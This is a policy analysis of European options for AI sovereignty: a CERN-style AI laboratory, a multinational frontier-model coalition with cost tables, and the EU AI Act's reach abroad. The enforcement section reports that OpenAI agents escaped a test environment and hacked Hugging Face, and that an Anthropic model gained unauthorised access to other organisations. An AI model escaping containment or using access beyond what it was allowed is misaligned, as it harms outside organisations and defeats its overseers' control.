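Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE, a European association of AI laboratories, think the Commission is "playing with words". They list six features that made CERN successful: it is based on a treaty, takes only public money, balances scientists and politicians on its council, has secure long-term funding, concentrates people and machines in one place, and sends researchers home with what they have learned. They find nothing like this in the gigafactories or in the Commission's programmes for AI in science.

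| | CERN | Centre for Future Generations' design | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty between states | EU joint undertaking | Contracts with companies |
| Money | Public | Mostly public at first | Mostly private |
| Control | One vote per member state | Votes partly weighted by investment | The companies that run each site |
| Location | One main site | One research hub and several data centres | Up to seven projects, some spread over several countries |
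| Results | Published | Open at first, restricted as risks grow | Up to each customer |

The complaint is fair. A gigafactory will rent out computers but have no research programme of its own, so it gives a European scientist in California little reason to come home. CAIRNE's description is not wrong just because its laboratories would benefit from a new research centre.

By the same six criteria, the Centre for Future Generations' design would not be a CERN either, because it has no treaty, accepts company money and leaves scientists off the board. Petropoulos and colleagues chose to do without a treaty because negotiating one could take years. EuroHPC, also a joint undertaking, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 employees in 2023, five years after it began.

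### Publish or protect?

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires that its results be "published or otherwise made generally available". Members give up little by agreeing to this, because a finding such as the mass of the Higgs boson cannot be used in an attack and does not compete with any company's product.

Criminals can use an advanced AI model as soon as its developer publishes it, and competitors can build products on it without paying for the training. A model kept secret can still be stolen, unlike a particle collider. Its parameters fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who steals them gets much of what the members paid for.

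The Centre for Future Generations proposes that a CERN for AI tighten access in three steps as its models become more capable. At first, it would publish its models. If a model was too dangerous to publish, vetted companies could license its parameters and build services on it. The institution would keep the parameters of the most dangerous models and let customers use these models only through its own servers.

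This conflict would become serious only if the institution succeeded. While its models were weaker than the best open-weight ones, publishing them would give criminals little they did not already have. Once its models were better, each release could give attackers something new, and the models would also become worth selling. The countries that had invested most would then have a commercial reason to stop publishing and the most votes on whether to stop. The members should therefore agree at the start which test results would end publication. Petropoulos and colleagues propose setting such thresholds early, for example for a model's abilities in synthetic biology, but the board would still approve major releases.

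Secrecy would also weaken other parts of the CERN model. Researchers who return home after a few years spread useful knowledge, which is one of CAIRNE's six features, but those returning from a secure laboratory might also spread secrets. Partial members would get less for their money as access to more of the work was restricted. A country that joined to get open models might also end up funding closed ones.

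Research on trustworthy AI has less of this problem, because its funders want competitors to copy the results. A laboratory doing this research would still have to withhold some findings, such as new ways around a model's safeguards, but it could stay much closer to CERN's openness than a model developer could.

### Speed, purchasing and national shares

CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator, in 1994, and regular research with it began in 2010. During those 16 years, the cost rose by hundreds of millions of Swiss francs and a fault put the machine out of action for more than a year. Physicists could wait because the Higgs boson would still be there to study. Taking that long to build an AI laboratory would be a bigger problem, because 16 years is several times the working life of its chips.

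Data centres are easier to build than colliders, and Chatham House notes that an institution can add chips and servers in stages. But the EU's process is slow by the industry's standards. Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and the call for bids opened in July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that sites should be selected in early 2027 and start operating within 18 months, so the first would open around the middle of 2028. The American company xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024, although the European sites would have far better chips.

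Fast-moving technology also complicates public purchasing. In November 2026 Brussels raised the chip requirements for gigafactories while the tender was open, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). A public buyer that keeps its original specification may get outdated machines, but changing it forces bidders to redo their plans and find more money. The institution proposed by the Centre for Future Generations could avoid some of this by buying chips in several rounds, as companies do.

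Governments that pay for a joint project also want contracts for their own companies. CERN makes a fairly small allowance for this. It generally buys from the lowest suitable bidder in its member states. But if a country has received too few contracts for what it pays, its companies can win by matching the lowest price, provided their original bid was within 20 per cent of it.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how much damage stronger national claims can do. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006, after Europe and Japan had argued for well over a year about the site. Japan gave way in return for extra jobs and contracts. Members contribute mostly finished parts rather than cash, so that each can give the work to its own industry. Some steel sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges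 that did not fit together well enough to weld. ITER's managers first planned to switch the reactor on in 2016 and now expect research to begin in 2034.

An AI project would face a different version of this pressure. Most of the €25 billion for data centres would go to American chip designers and their Asian manufacturers, and no rule on national shares could change that, so European governments would compete for the buildings and the staff instead. The EU already expects its seven gigafactories to cover at least seven countries. The consortium that includes Nokia wants to spread a single one across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Splitting the chips between sites is a handicap for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, though it does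 little harm if hundreds of firms rent a few each.

### A smaller laboratory

In 2024 Chatham House assessed a CERN for AI focused on safety and found it a credible way to produce things that companies have little reason to supply, such as shared tests of model robustness and tools for outside auditors. A public laboratory could also offer researchers a career outside the large technology companies, and having many member states would make it harder for any one company or government to control.

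Chatham House was less sure that the laboratory could study the most important models. The laboratory would probably not own any of them, so it would depend on companies that want to protect their designs, and its researchers would work far from the people building the systems. Some harms also appear only when people use a model in a particular setting, such as a school or a court, and researchers at a central laboratory would not see them. Chatham House concluded that a CERN for AI could help with parts of safety research but might prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

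Events since then have strengthened some of these doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute can test new models without a treaty, so a new international body looks less necessary for gaining access. A treaty among European countries would not have prevented the institute's brief loss of access in September, because it would not have bound the White House.

A laboratory for trustworthy AI still seems the best of the three projects for countries that do not control a leading developer. It could publish most of its work, would remain useful even if its own models never reached the frontier, and could begin with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. It could also start small. The money Canada and Germany have promised LawZero for this kind of research is less than 1 per cent of the Centre for Future Generations' proposed budget. More countries could join them, and pay for larger data centres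 only if the early results justified tests on larger models.

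## Could a coalition of countries build its own frontier model?

A CERN for AI would start with research and might build frontier models later, while other proposals aim for a frontier model from the start. In November 2025, Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, argued that middle powers could together afford a model that none could afford alone. Just after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years.

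### A cost that countries can share

A developer pays once to train a model, however many people use it, while the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. If ten countries split the cost of a $5 billion training run equally, each pays $500 million for a complete model, which it can run for its own population at its own expense.

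The members would also pool chips, researchers and data. They could start with Europe's public supercomputers and add the planned AI gigafactories, linking data centres across borders for some of the work. High salaries and a project worth joining might bring home researchers who now work in California. Most training text is already public, but developers also pay experts large sums to write and label more examples. Members could share this cost and add data from their own industries.

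Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and of the leading cluster of chips, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.48 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The training cost figures start from an estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. They grow 2.4-fold a year, as costs did for the largest models between 2016 and 2024, and exclude staff costs.

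The 2026 figure looks low, though it is hard to check directly because developers rarely publish what a training run costs. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, a forecast included in the memo's own notes. By Leicht's account, Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month in mid-2026 to rent one cluster, which is more than the 2026 figure for a whole training run. The comparison is rough, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

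Even if a training run cost $10 billion, ten countries could fund it with $1 billion each. Most of Leicht's $500 billion figure is for things other than the training run.

### Where $500 billion would go

| Item | $ billion | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | 80 | Cheaper electricity for industry, payments to host regions and to people the project harms |
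| Staff | 65 | Some 3,150 people, many from American companies |
| Company buyouts | 25 | The useful parts of existing developers, roughly half the sector |
| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new data centres open |
| Energy and grid | 13 | $3 billion for power, $10 billion for grid upgrades and generation |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
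| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Leicht says he is not an expert on chips and is confident only that his figures are the right order of magnitude. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years at that rate would cost only $3 billion to $4.8 billion. His separate staff costs add up to $62.5 billion, not $65 billion. Both discrepancies are small compared with the cost of the chips, which is more than half the budget. Three million chips is five times the minimum of 600,000 that the EU's seven planned gigafactories would have in total.

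To start work at once, the project would take over public supercomputers from the scientists who now use them, a drawback the table does not include.

Leicht's total is far above the Blueprint's figures mainly because it covers different things. Abecassis and colleagues give the price of one training run and one cluster, not a full budget. They say that infrastructure would cost tens of billions and that staying competitive requires continuous research, which Leicht tries to price. Before the final run, a developer tests many ideas at smaller scale, and most of them fail. It also runs large numbers of its own coding agents, which need chips too, and spends much more than it used to on training after the main run. Then it has to start on the next model. Without the political compensation and the company buyouts, Leicht's total would still be about $380 billion to $405 billion.

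The two proposals also differ on whether better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and want the partnership to bet on new approaches. Leicht answers that the low cost figures cited for Chinese models cover only the final training run. He thinks that if a much better method exists, a company with more chips will probably find it first. He calls LawZero, which Bengio founded, a long shot.

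Chinese open-weight models show that a developer with fewer chips can stay within four to eight months of the American leaders, but none has overtaken them. A coalition that would accept a model near the frontier might therefore spend far less than $500 billion, while one that insists on parity should probably plan for something like Leicht's figure.

Leicht's budget comes to about $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. In 2025, Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund to spend over twelve years. But according to Brookings, five American technology companies together expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match them. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer and the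 leaders further ahead.

### Who would join, and who would run it

Leicht's ideal coalition would include the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with the United States, so he expects the coalition to begin with the EU, Canada and Australia and let others join later at a higher price. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access on slightly worse terms, without full votes.

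The project would be a company organised like a leading American developer, because that is the only kind of organisation known to have built a frontier model. About seven founders with outstanding research records would run it. It would have offices in several cities and absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but not their management structures or brands, which Leicht thinks top researchers no longer believe in.

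Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior politician or official with a small expert staff. The czars would explain the governments' demands to the company and the company's needs to the governments, and nobody else in government would give the company instructions. The aim is to stop ministries from slowing the work down. But the arrangement also gives a handful of people great influence over a project that spends $125 billion a year, most of it public money, and Leicht says little about how parliaments would supervise them.

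### Getting chips and coding agents from a rival

The coalition would have to buy its most important equipment from the United States, the country it wants to be independent of. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it American. Leicht expects the US government to object. It restricted Fable 5 because it feared the model's cyber abilities, so it would be unlikely to want Europeans to build an equivalent that it could not restrict.

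Leicht thinks Washington might treat its allies worse than China, to which it has allowed some chip sales. American officials worry that if they cut China off, it will learn to make its own chips. Europe would not have its own chips in five years either way, so refusing to sell to Europe carries less risk.

His answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales to the project, the members would restrict American companies' access to lithography machines, materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which depends on these supplies, likes to have many customers and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. The members would ask only to keep buying chips, a much smaller demand than access to every American model.

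This protection is weakest for the coalition that Leicht thinks most likely. Without South Korea, it has no leverage over memory chips and would have to rely on ASML. Chipmakers could go without ASML's new machines for longer than buyers could go without memory chips. The United States could also retaliate outside AI, as it could against any use of chokepoints.

Coding agents are another weak point. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people at leading developers by 2027, and the best ones are American. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival ones. The project could pay OpenAI or another company a high price for agents for the first year or so, perhaps offering to run them on the project's own chips, and then switch to agents it had built itself. If that failed, it could start from Chinese open-weight agents and accept slower progress.

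Leicht also hopes that Americans will dismiss the project as another European failure until it is too late to stop. But its backers have to persuade treasuries to lend it hundreds of billions and researchers to give up shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and they probably could not do that without Washington noticing.

### Would the members stay?

The United States could undermine the coalition by offering just one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht would make members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. A country that left would lose its contribution and its share of the company. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make joining riskier, particularly for a small country with a close American alliance.

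The members also belong to a rival coalition, the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. In November 2026 the United States was trying to turn it into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to the pact's vague definitions and to the risk to their freedom to regulate. They are evidently willing to resist some American demands, though holding out against tariffs would be much harder than objecting to the pact's text.

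Keeping voters' support may be harder than keeping allies' support. The project would take perhaps two years to produce a frontier model, and in that time AI might become less popular and electricity more expensive. The $80 billion is meant to maintain voters' support, and Leicht himself describes it as a package of bribes. He notes that governments spent far more on protecting their economies from Covid and high energy prices.

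### Who would buy the model?

Leicht sees no ordinary business case for a coalition model. Even well-funded companies just behind the leaders have struggled. xAI, for example, now rents chips to Anthropic. He compares a frontier model to a warplane, which a government buys for security without expecting a profit. Governments and companies with high security needs would be the first customers, and the coalition might push other firms to use the model even when American ones were available. The coalition could later sell the model to countries that trust neither the United States nor China.

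Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that hospitals, banks and other regulated industries would pay for AI they can control and rely on, and that American companies have not met this demand. That may be true, but a developer can serve such customers with a good open-weight model, so this demand is a weak reason to build a frontier model.

The warplane comparison also makes the project look cheaper than it is. An air force can fly the same aircraft for thirty years. Leicht estimates that a new model keeps its value as a frontier model for about three months, and that the chips that trained it last around four years. After the initial $500 billion, members would have to keep paying for new models and chips to stay at the frontier.

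### What Airbus did

Supporters of a joint project often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) uses it as a model for cooperation among middle powers. Leicht borrows its ownership arrangements, under which governments would carry the early risk, own the company and sell part of it if it succeeded.

The history of Airbus is encouraging on two of the objections. Britain's government pulled out in 1969, before the French and German partners had formally set up the company, but a British firm kept making the wings and Britain returned ten years later. The project survived because work had already begun and the British firm had its own reasons to continue. The American company General Electric also made the engines for the first Airbus, so it gained from the plane's success, as Nvidia would from an AI project's.

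Airbus had much more time, however. It did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, more than thirty years after its founding. Airlines would buy a European aircraft that arrived years after its American competitor if the price and running costs were right, but an AI model that arrives years late is worth very little. Airbus is therefore good evidence that European governments can own a successful company together, but not that they can build one in four years.

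### One more competitor

A new frontier developer could make AI more dangerous. Existing companies would have another competitor to stay ahead of, criminals and spies would have another set of models to steal, and any agreement to slow AI development would have to include one more party.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that responsible development would be one of the project's strategic goals. The project would not have to please shareholders, so it could spend more on making models trustworthy. They expect this to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies, which would then have to improve their conduct to keep staff. Leicht adds that the project could avoid the most harmful consumer products, because it would not depend on selling them.

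Competition may weaken a commitment to safety, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with safety as a stated purpose, and both now compete to release the most capable model. Leicht's plan counts anything short of the frontier as failure, so a safety team that wanted a six-month delay would be asking the project to fail. The Blueprint is easier to reconcile with caution because it argues that a model near the frontier would still be useful. For safety to do more than attract recruits, the founding agreement should name the test results that would stop a training run and give the decision to someone outside the company.

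### Half measures

Leicht thinks a cheaper version would be worse than nothing as an answer to an American lockdown. If the United States keeps its best models for itself and they bring a decisive advantage, a developer some months behind does not remove that advantage and may fall further back. If the United States keeps selling its models, buying them is cheaper than building inferior ones. He sees no reason in either case for governments to pool large sums for a fast follower, although he is happy for them to encourage one through ordinary economic policy.

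This leaves out cases in between, including the one that prompted Leicht's essay. The June cut-off lasted eighteen days and affected only the newest models. A fast follower would have helped a bank or a ministry during that time, and would help more in a six-month cut-off. Leicht is right that it would not protect a country from falling steadily behind.

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepts most of Leicht's reasoning but worries that it will become an excuse for doing nothing. As a cheaper first step, guywj proposes that the same coalition use its chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. ASML alone has given the Netherlands almost no leverage, since the United States can apply pressure in so many other areas, but Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian energy might together be harder to ignore. The members save $500 billion if the bargaining works,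 and if the coalition falls apart, they learn before spending that money that it would not have survived the larger project.

I̶t is a sensible order, but it has two costs that the reply passes over.

Bargaining first would warn the US government and give it time to find other suppliers. It would also take months, and Leicht estimates that each half-year of delay adds $100 billion or more to the cost of the model.

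### National champions

Most governments have chosen to support their own companies instead. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British taskforce that decided a "BritGPT" was a poor use of public money, argues for this approach. The World Bank concluded in 1969 that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, yet by 1981 it was calling the Korean steelmaker POSCO the world's most efficient. On this view, state-backed national laboratories should build good open models as an always-available fallback, while governments keep buying American AI. The laboratories could cooperate informally and perhaps merge later. Starting nationally avoids long arguments over who pays and who benefits, but each country then pays separately for much of the same work.

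Cohere, based in Toronto, is the nearest thing to a national champion shared by two countries. In September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). In October Canada promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to computing in the country by 2030 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). Canada will pay in stages and check progress.

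Cohere's whole financing round could reach $7 billion, according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026). That is little more than 1 per cent of Leicht's budget. It could pay for a useful supplier of secure AI to governments and businesses, but not for a frontier developer on the scale Leicht proposes. Even this sovereign champion has its American chip supplier, Nvidia, as a shareholder.

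Mistral also works with Nvidia as a member of the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that build open models together (GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*). In December 2026 Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other European groups promised to speed up their work on AI, with projects that might yield up to €150 billion a year (Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026)). A joint project would badly need industrial customers like these, and Mistral is finding them without such a project.

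### What governments have agreed

Canada has been the most active in looking for partners. In December 2025, Canada and Germany listed frontier AI among possible areas of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Joint statement by Canada's Minister Solomon and Germany's Minister Wildberger*, 2025). The same month, Canada and the EU agreed to explore joint research on new AI designs, linked to the EU's Frontier AI initiative (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). In March 2026, Canada and Norway went a little further and committed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle" (Government of Norway, *Canada-Norway joint statement on AI*, 2026), which is close to the Blueprint's idea.

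Canada joined EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, at the Canada-EU summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026, so its researchers and companies can apply to use the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada might add its own planned C$890 million public supercomputer to the network. In their *Joint Statement* (Canada and the European Union, 2026), the leaders also promised to work together on computing, data and AI models. But Loupia (2026) points out in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Canada and Europe together still lag behind the giant American data centres.

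None of the money announced with these agreements was for building a frontier model together. The closest thing to joint development is LawZero, which Canada and Germany both fund. If the EU, Canada and Australia split Leicht's $500 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, Canada's share would be about $45 billion, dozens of times its investment in Cohere.

### When would it make sense to start?

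Leicht does not yet favour the project. He would rather see allies trade what they are good at for access to American AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind if governments really wanted the project and the United States blocked that trade, for example by restricting chips for allied data centres.

The problem with this test is that the project needs three million of those chips, so an American ban would make starting almost impossible even though it would also be the best reason to start. A government that takes the worst case seriously therefore has to buy some of the equipment before it knows whether it will need it. It could reasonably begin with data centres that it controls, because they can run open-weight models during a cut-off even if the coalition never forms. Meanwhile, governments could agree on draft terms and approach possible founders, which would cost almost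 nothing by comparison and could save months later.

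## Can one region's rules change how AI is built elsewhere?

A region with a large market can influence AI built elsewhere by passing a law, which costs much less than building a frontier model. Companies that have to follow the law to sell in that market may find it easiest to follow it everywhere. EU rules on privacy, chemicals and product safety have often spread this way. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect.

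The EU's rules can spread in two ways. Companies may apply them worldwide because a separate version for Europe would cost more, or other governments may copy them. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law of 2018, spread in both ways. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites let American users delete their data and take it elsewhere, two of the GDPR's main rights. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

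Siegmann and Anderljung asked whether the EU's AI Act would spread too. At the time it was a proposal aimed mainly at "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices. They tentatively expected both forms of the effect for parts of the law. They also thought companies would probably apply some of the rules to general-purpose models worldwide, if the final law covered such models. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Legislators added duties for the makers of the largest models after ChatGPT appeared, so the part of the Act that matters most for transformative AI did not exist when either forecast came out.

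### What the EU requires

Since August 2025, every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk, and the AI Office can add smaller models to this category.

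The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework setting out the risks it will look for and how much of each it will accept. The developer tests each new model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. Then it adds safeguards, protects the model against theft and reports the results to the AI Office. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified people.

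The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

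Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that these powers apply wherever a company is based, and that refusing a request for information can lead to a fine. The highest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed for a year at the level it told investors to expect for the second quarter of 2026, 3 per cent of its turnover would be about $1.3 billion.

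In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "AI Omnibus", part of an effort to simplify EU law. The Omnibus bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and it delays some of the Act's other rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, will start in December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on the largest models, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it expanded the AI Office's powers.

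### One version or two?

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the first form of the Brussels effect as a business calculation. A company that has made a product that meets EU rules can sell the same product elsewhere or pay to maintain a second version.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year outside the EU, and applying an EU rule worldwide would make its model slightly less attractive, losing it 1 per cent of those sales, or $200 million. If the rule affects how the company trains the model, a separate version would need a second training run, costing perhaps $1 billion, so the company will apply the rule everywhere. If the rule requires only a filter on the model's answers, the company can switch the filter on for European users for a few million dollars, and everyone else will get the model without it.

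The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about training, security and testing, and weakest for rules about what users see. A developer that has tested a model for the AI Office has also tested it for Kenya and Brazil, because the model is the same. However, a company can still cheaply separate the markets by releasing the model in America first and in Europe some months later, once the paperwork is ready.

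The other conditions hold less firmly for frontier models:

- **A large market.** Siegmann and Anderljung's sources put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 to 22 per cent. No company would give that up lightly. But a developer that is short of chips could sell the computing power it withheld from Europe to customers elsewhere, so leaving would cost it less than its European sales suggest.
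- **Stricter rules than elsewhere.** The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank.
- **Credible enforcement.** The legal powers are strong but new, and the AI Office began with an enforcement team of 38, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.
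- **Customers who cannot move.** A hospital in Lyon cannot relocate to buy a better model. A multinational could move some of its AI work to an American office, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

Open-weight models are the biggest gap. Once a Chinese developer has published a model, the Commission can fine the company but cannot retrieve the copies. A developer with few European sales also has little to lose by ignoring the fine.

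### What has changed so far

The leading companies publish safety frameworks similar to those the Code describes, but most of them started before they had to. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 20 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the companies' existing frameworks matched much of the Code, which suggests that its drafters borrowed from the industry.

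The law may matter more for companies that had done less safety work. In a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The law also makes promises harder to drop, because a company can quietly weaken a voluntary policy but has to explain itself to a regulator if it weakens its framework under the Code. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code. That shows the company took the deadline seriously, but not that it changed its practices.

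A widely reported figure exaggerates the EU AI Act's reach. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47 per cent of those citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13 per cent of the companies had any formal AI governance framework, and about half of those cited the Act, so the 47 per cent is roughly 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Many of these companies are probably legally obliged to follow the Act, because it covers any company whose AI people use in the EU, although Hajdari describes them as having no such obligation.

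Companies have also withheld products from Europe, though often because of other laws. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules. Meta's Llama 4 licence bars people and companies in the EU from using the versions that handle images. An opinion article in the Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, gives other examples of American companies that changed only their European services.

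The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows both responses. In January 2026, users were making sexualised pictures of real people with it on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and authorities in Britain and California began investigations. X then stopped all users from having Grok's account edit real people into revealing clothes, but it blocked some other images only in countries where they are illegal. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month under the Digital Services Act. Public outrage probably did as much as any regulator to change the product.

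### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

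In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption prevents the AI Office from acting on these incidents. The Commission could reply that the Code calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, and that a company that cannot contain a model during testing may not be able to contain it after release. This argument is sensible as policy, but a court might still read the exemption literally.

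If the lawyers are right, the EU has little power over unreleased models, which may be the ones that matter most. A company could use one to automate AI research for months without selling it in Europe. The EU also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (quoted in Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

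### Laws closer to the developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. Dunne (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set, in which California requires transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
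| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Optional | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Optional | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much as in California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

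All of these laws require the largest developers to write a safety framework and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. The American thresholds for training compute are ten times the EU's. According to CSIS, public data in May 2026 showed only three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so the real numbers are probably higher.

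California can regulate more of what happens inside an AI company than the EU can. Under SB 53, the largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and most of those employees live in the state. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times, while the EU was still arguing about whether its law applied.

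But the American penalties are tiny. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Anthropic would earn that in about twelve minutes at its second-quarter rate. A state where an industry is based also has more to lose by regulating it. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 after strong opposition from companies. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluations from both the California and New York bills before passing them, while Illinois, which has no leading developer, kept the requirement.

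A foreign country with Illinois's population of about 13 million could not count on the same result. An American company can delay a launch in Belgium, but it would struggle to cut one state out of its home market, and Illinois can enforce its law through American courts. A government close to the developers has better access to what happens inside them, and one with a large market can threaten bigger penalties. The EU has only the large market, and most middle powers have neither advantage.

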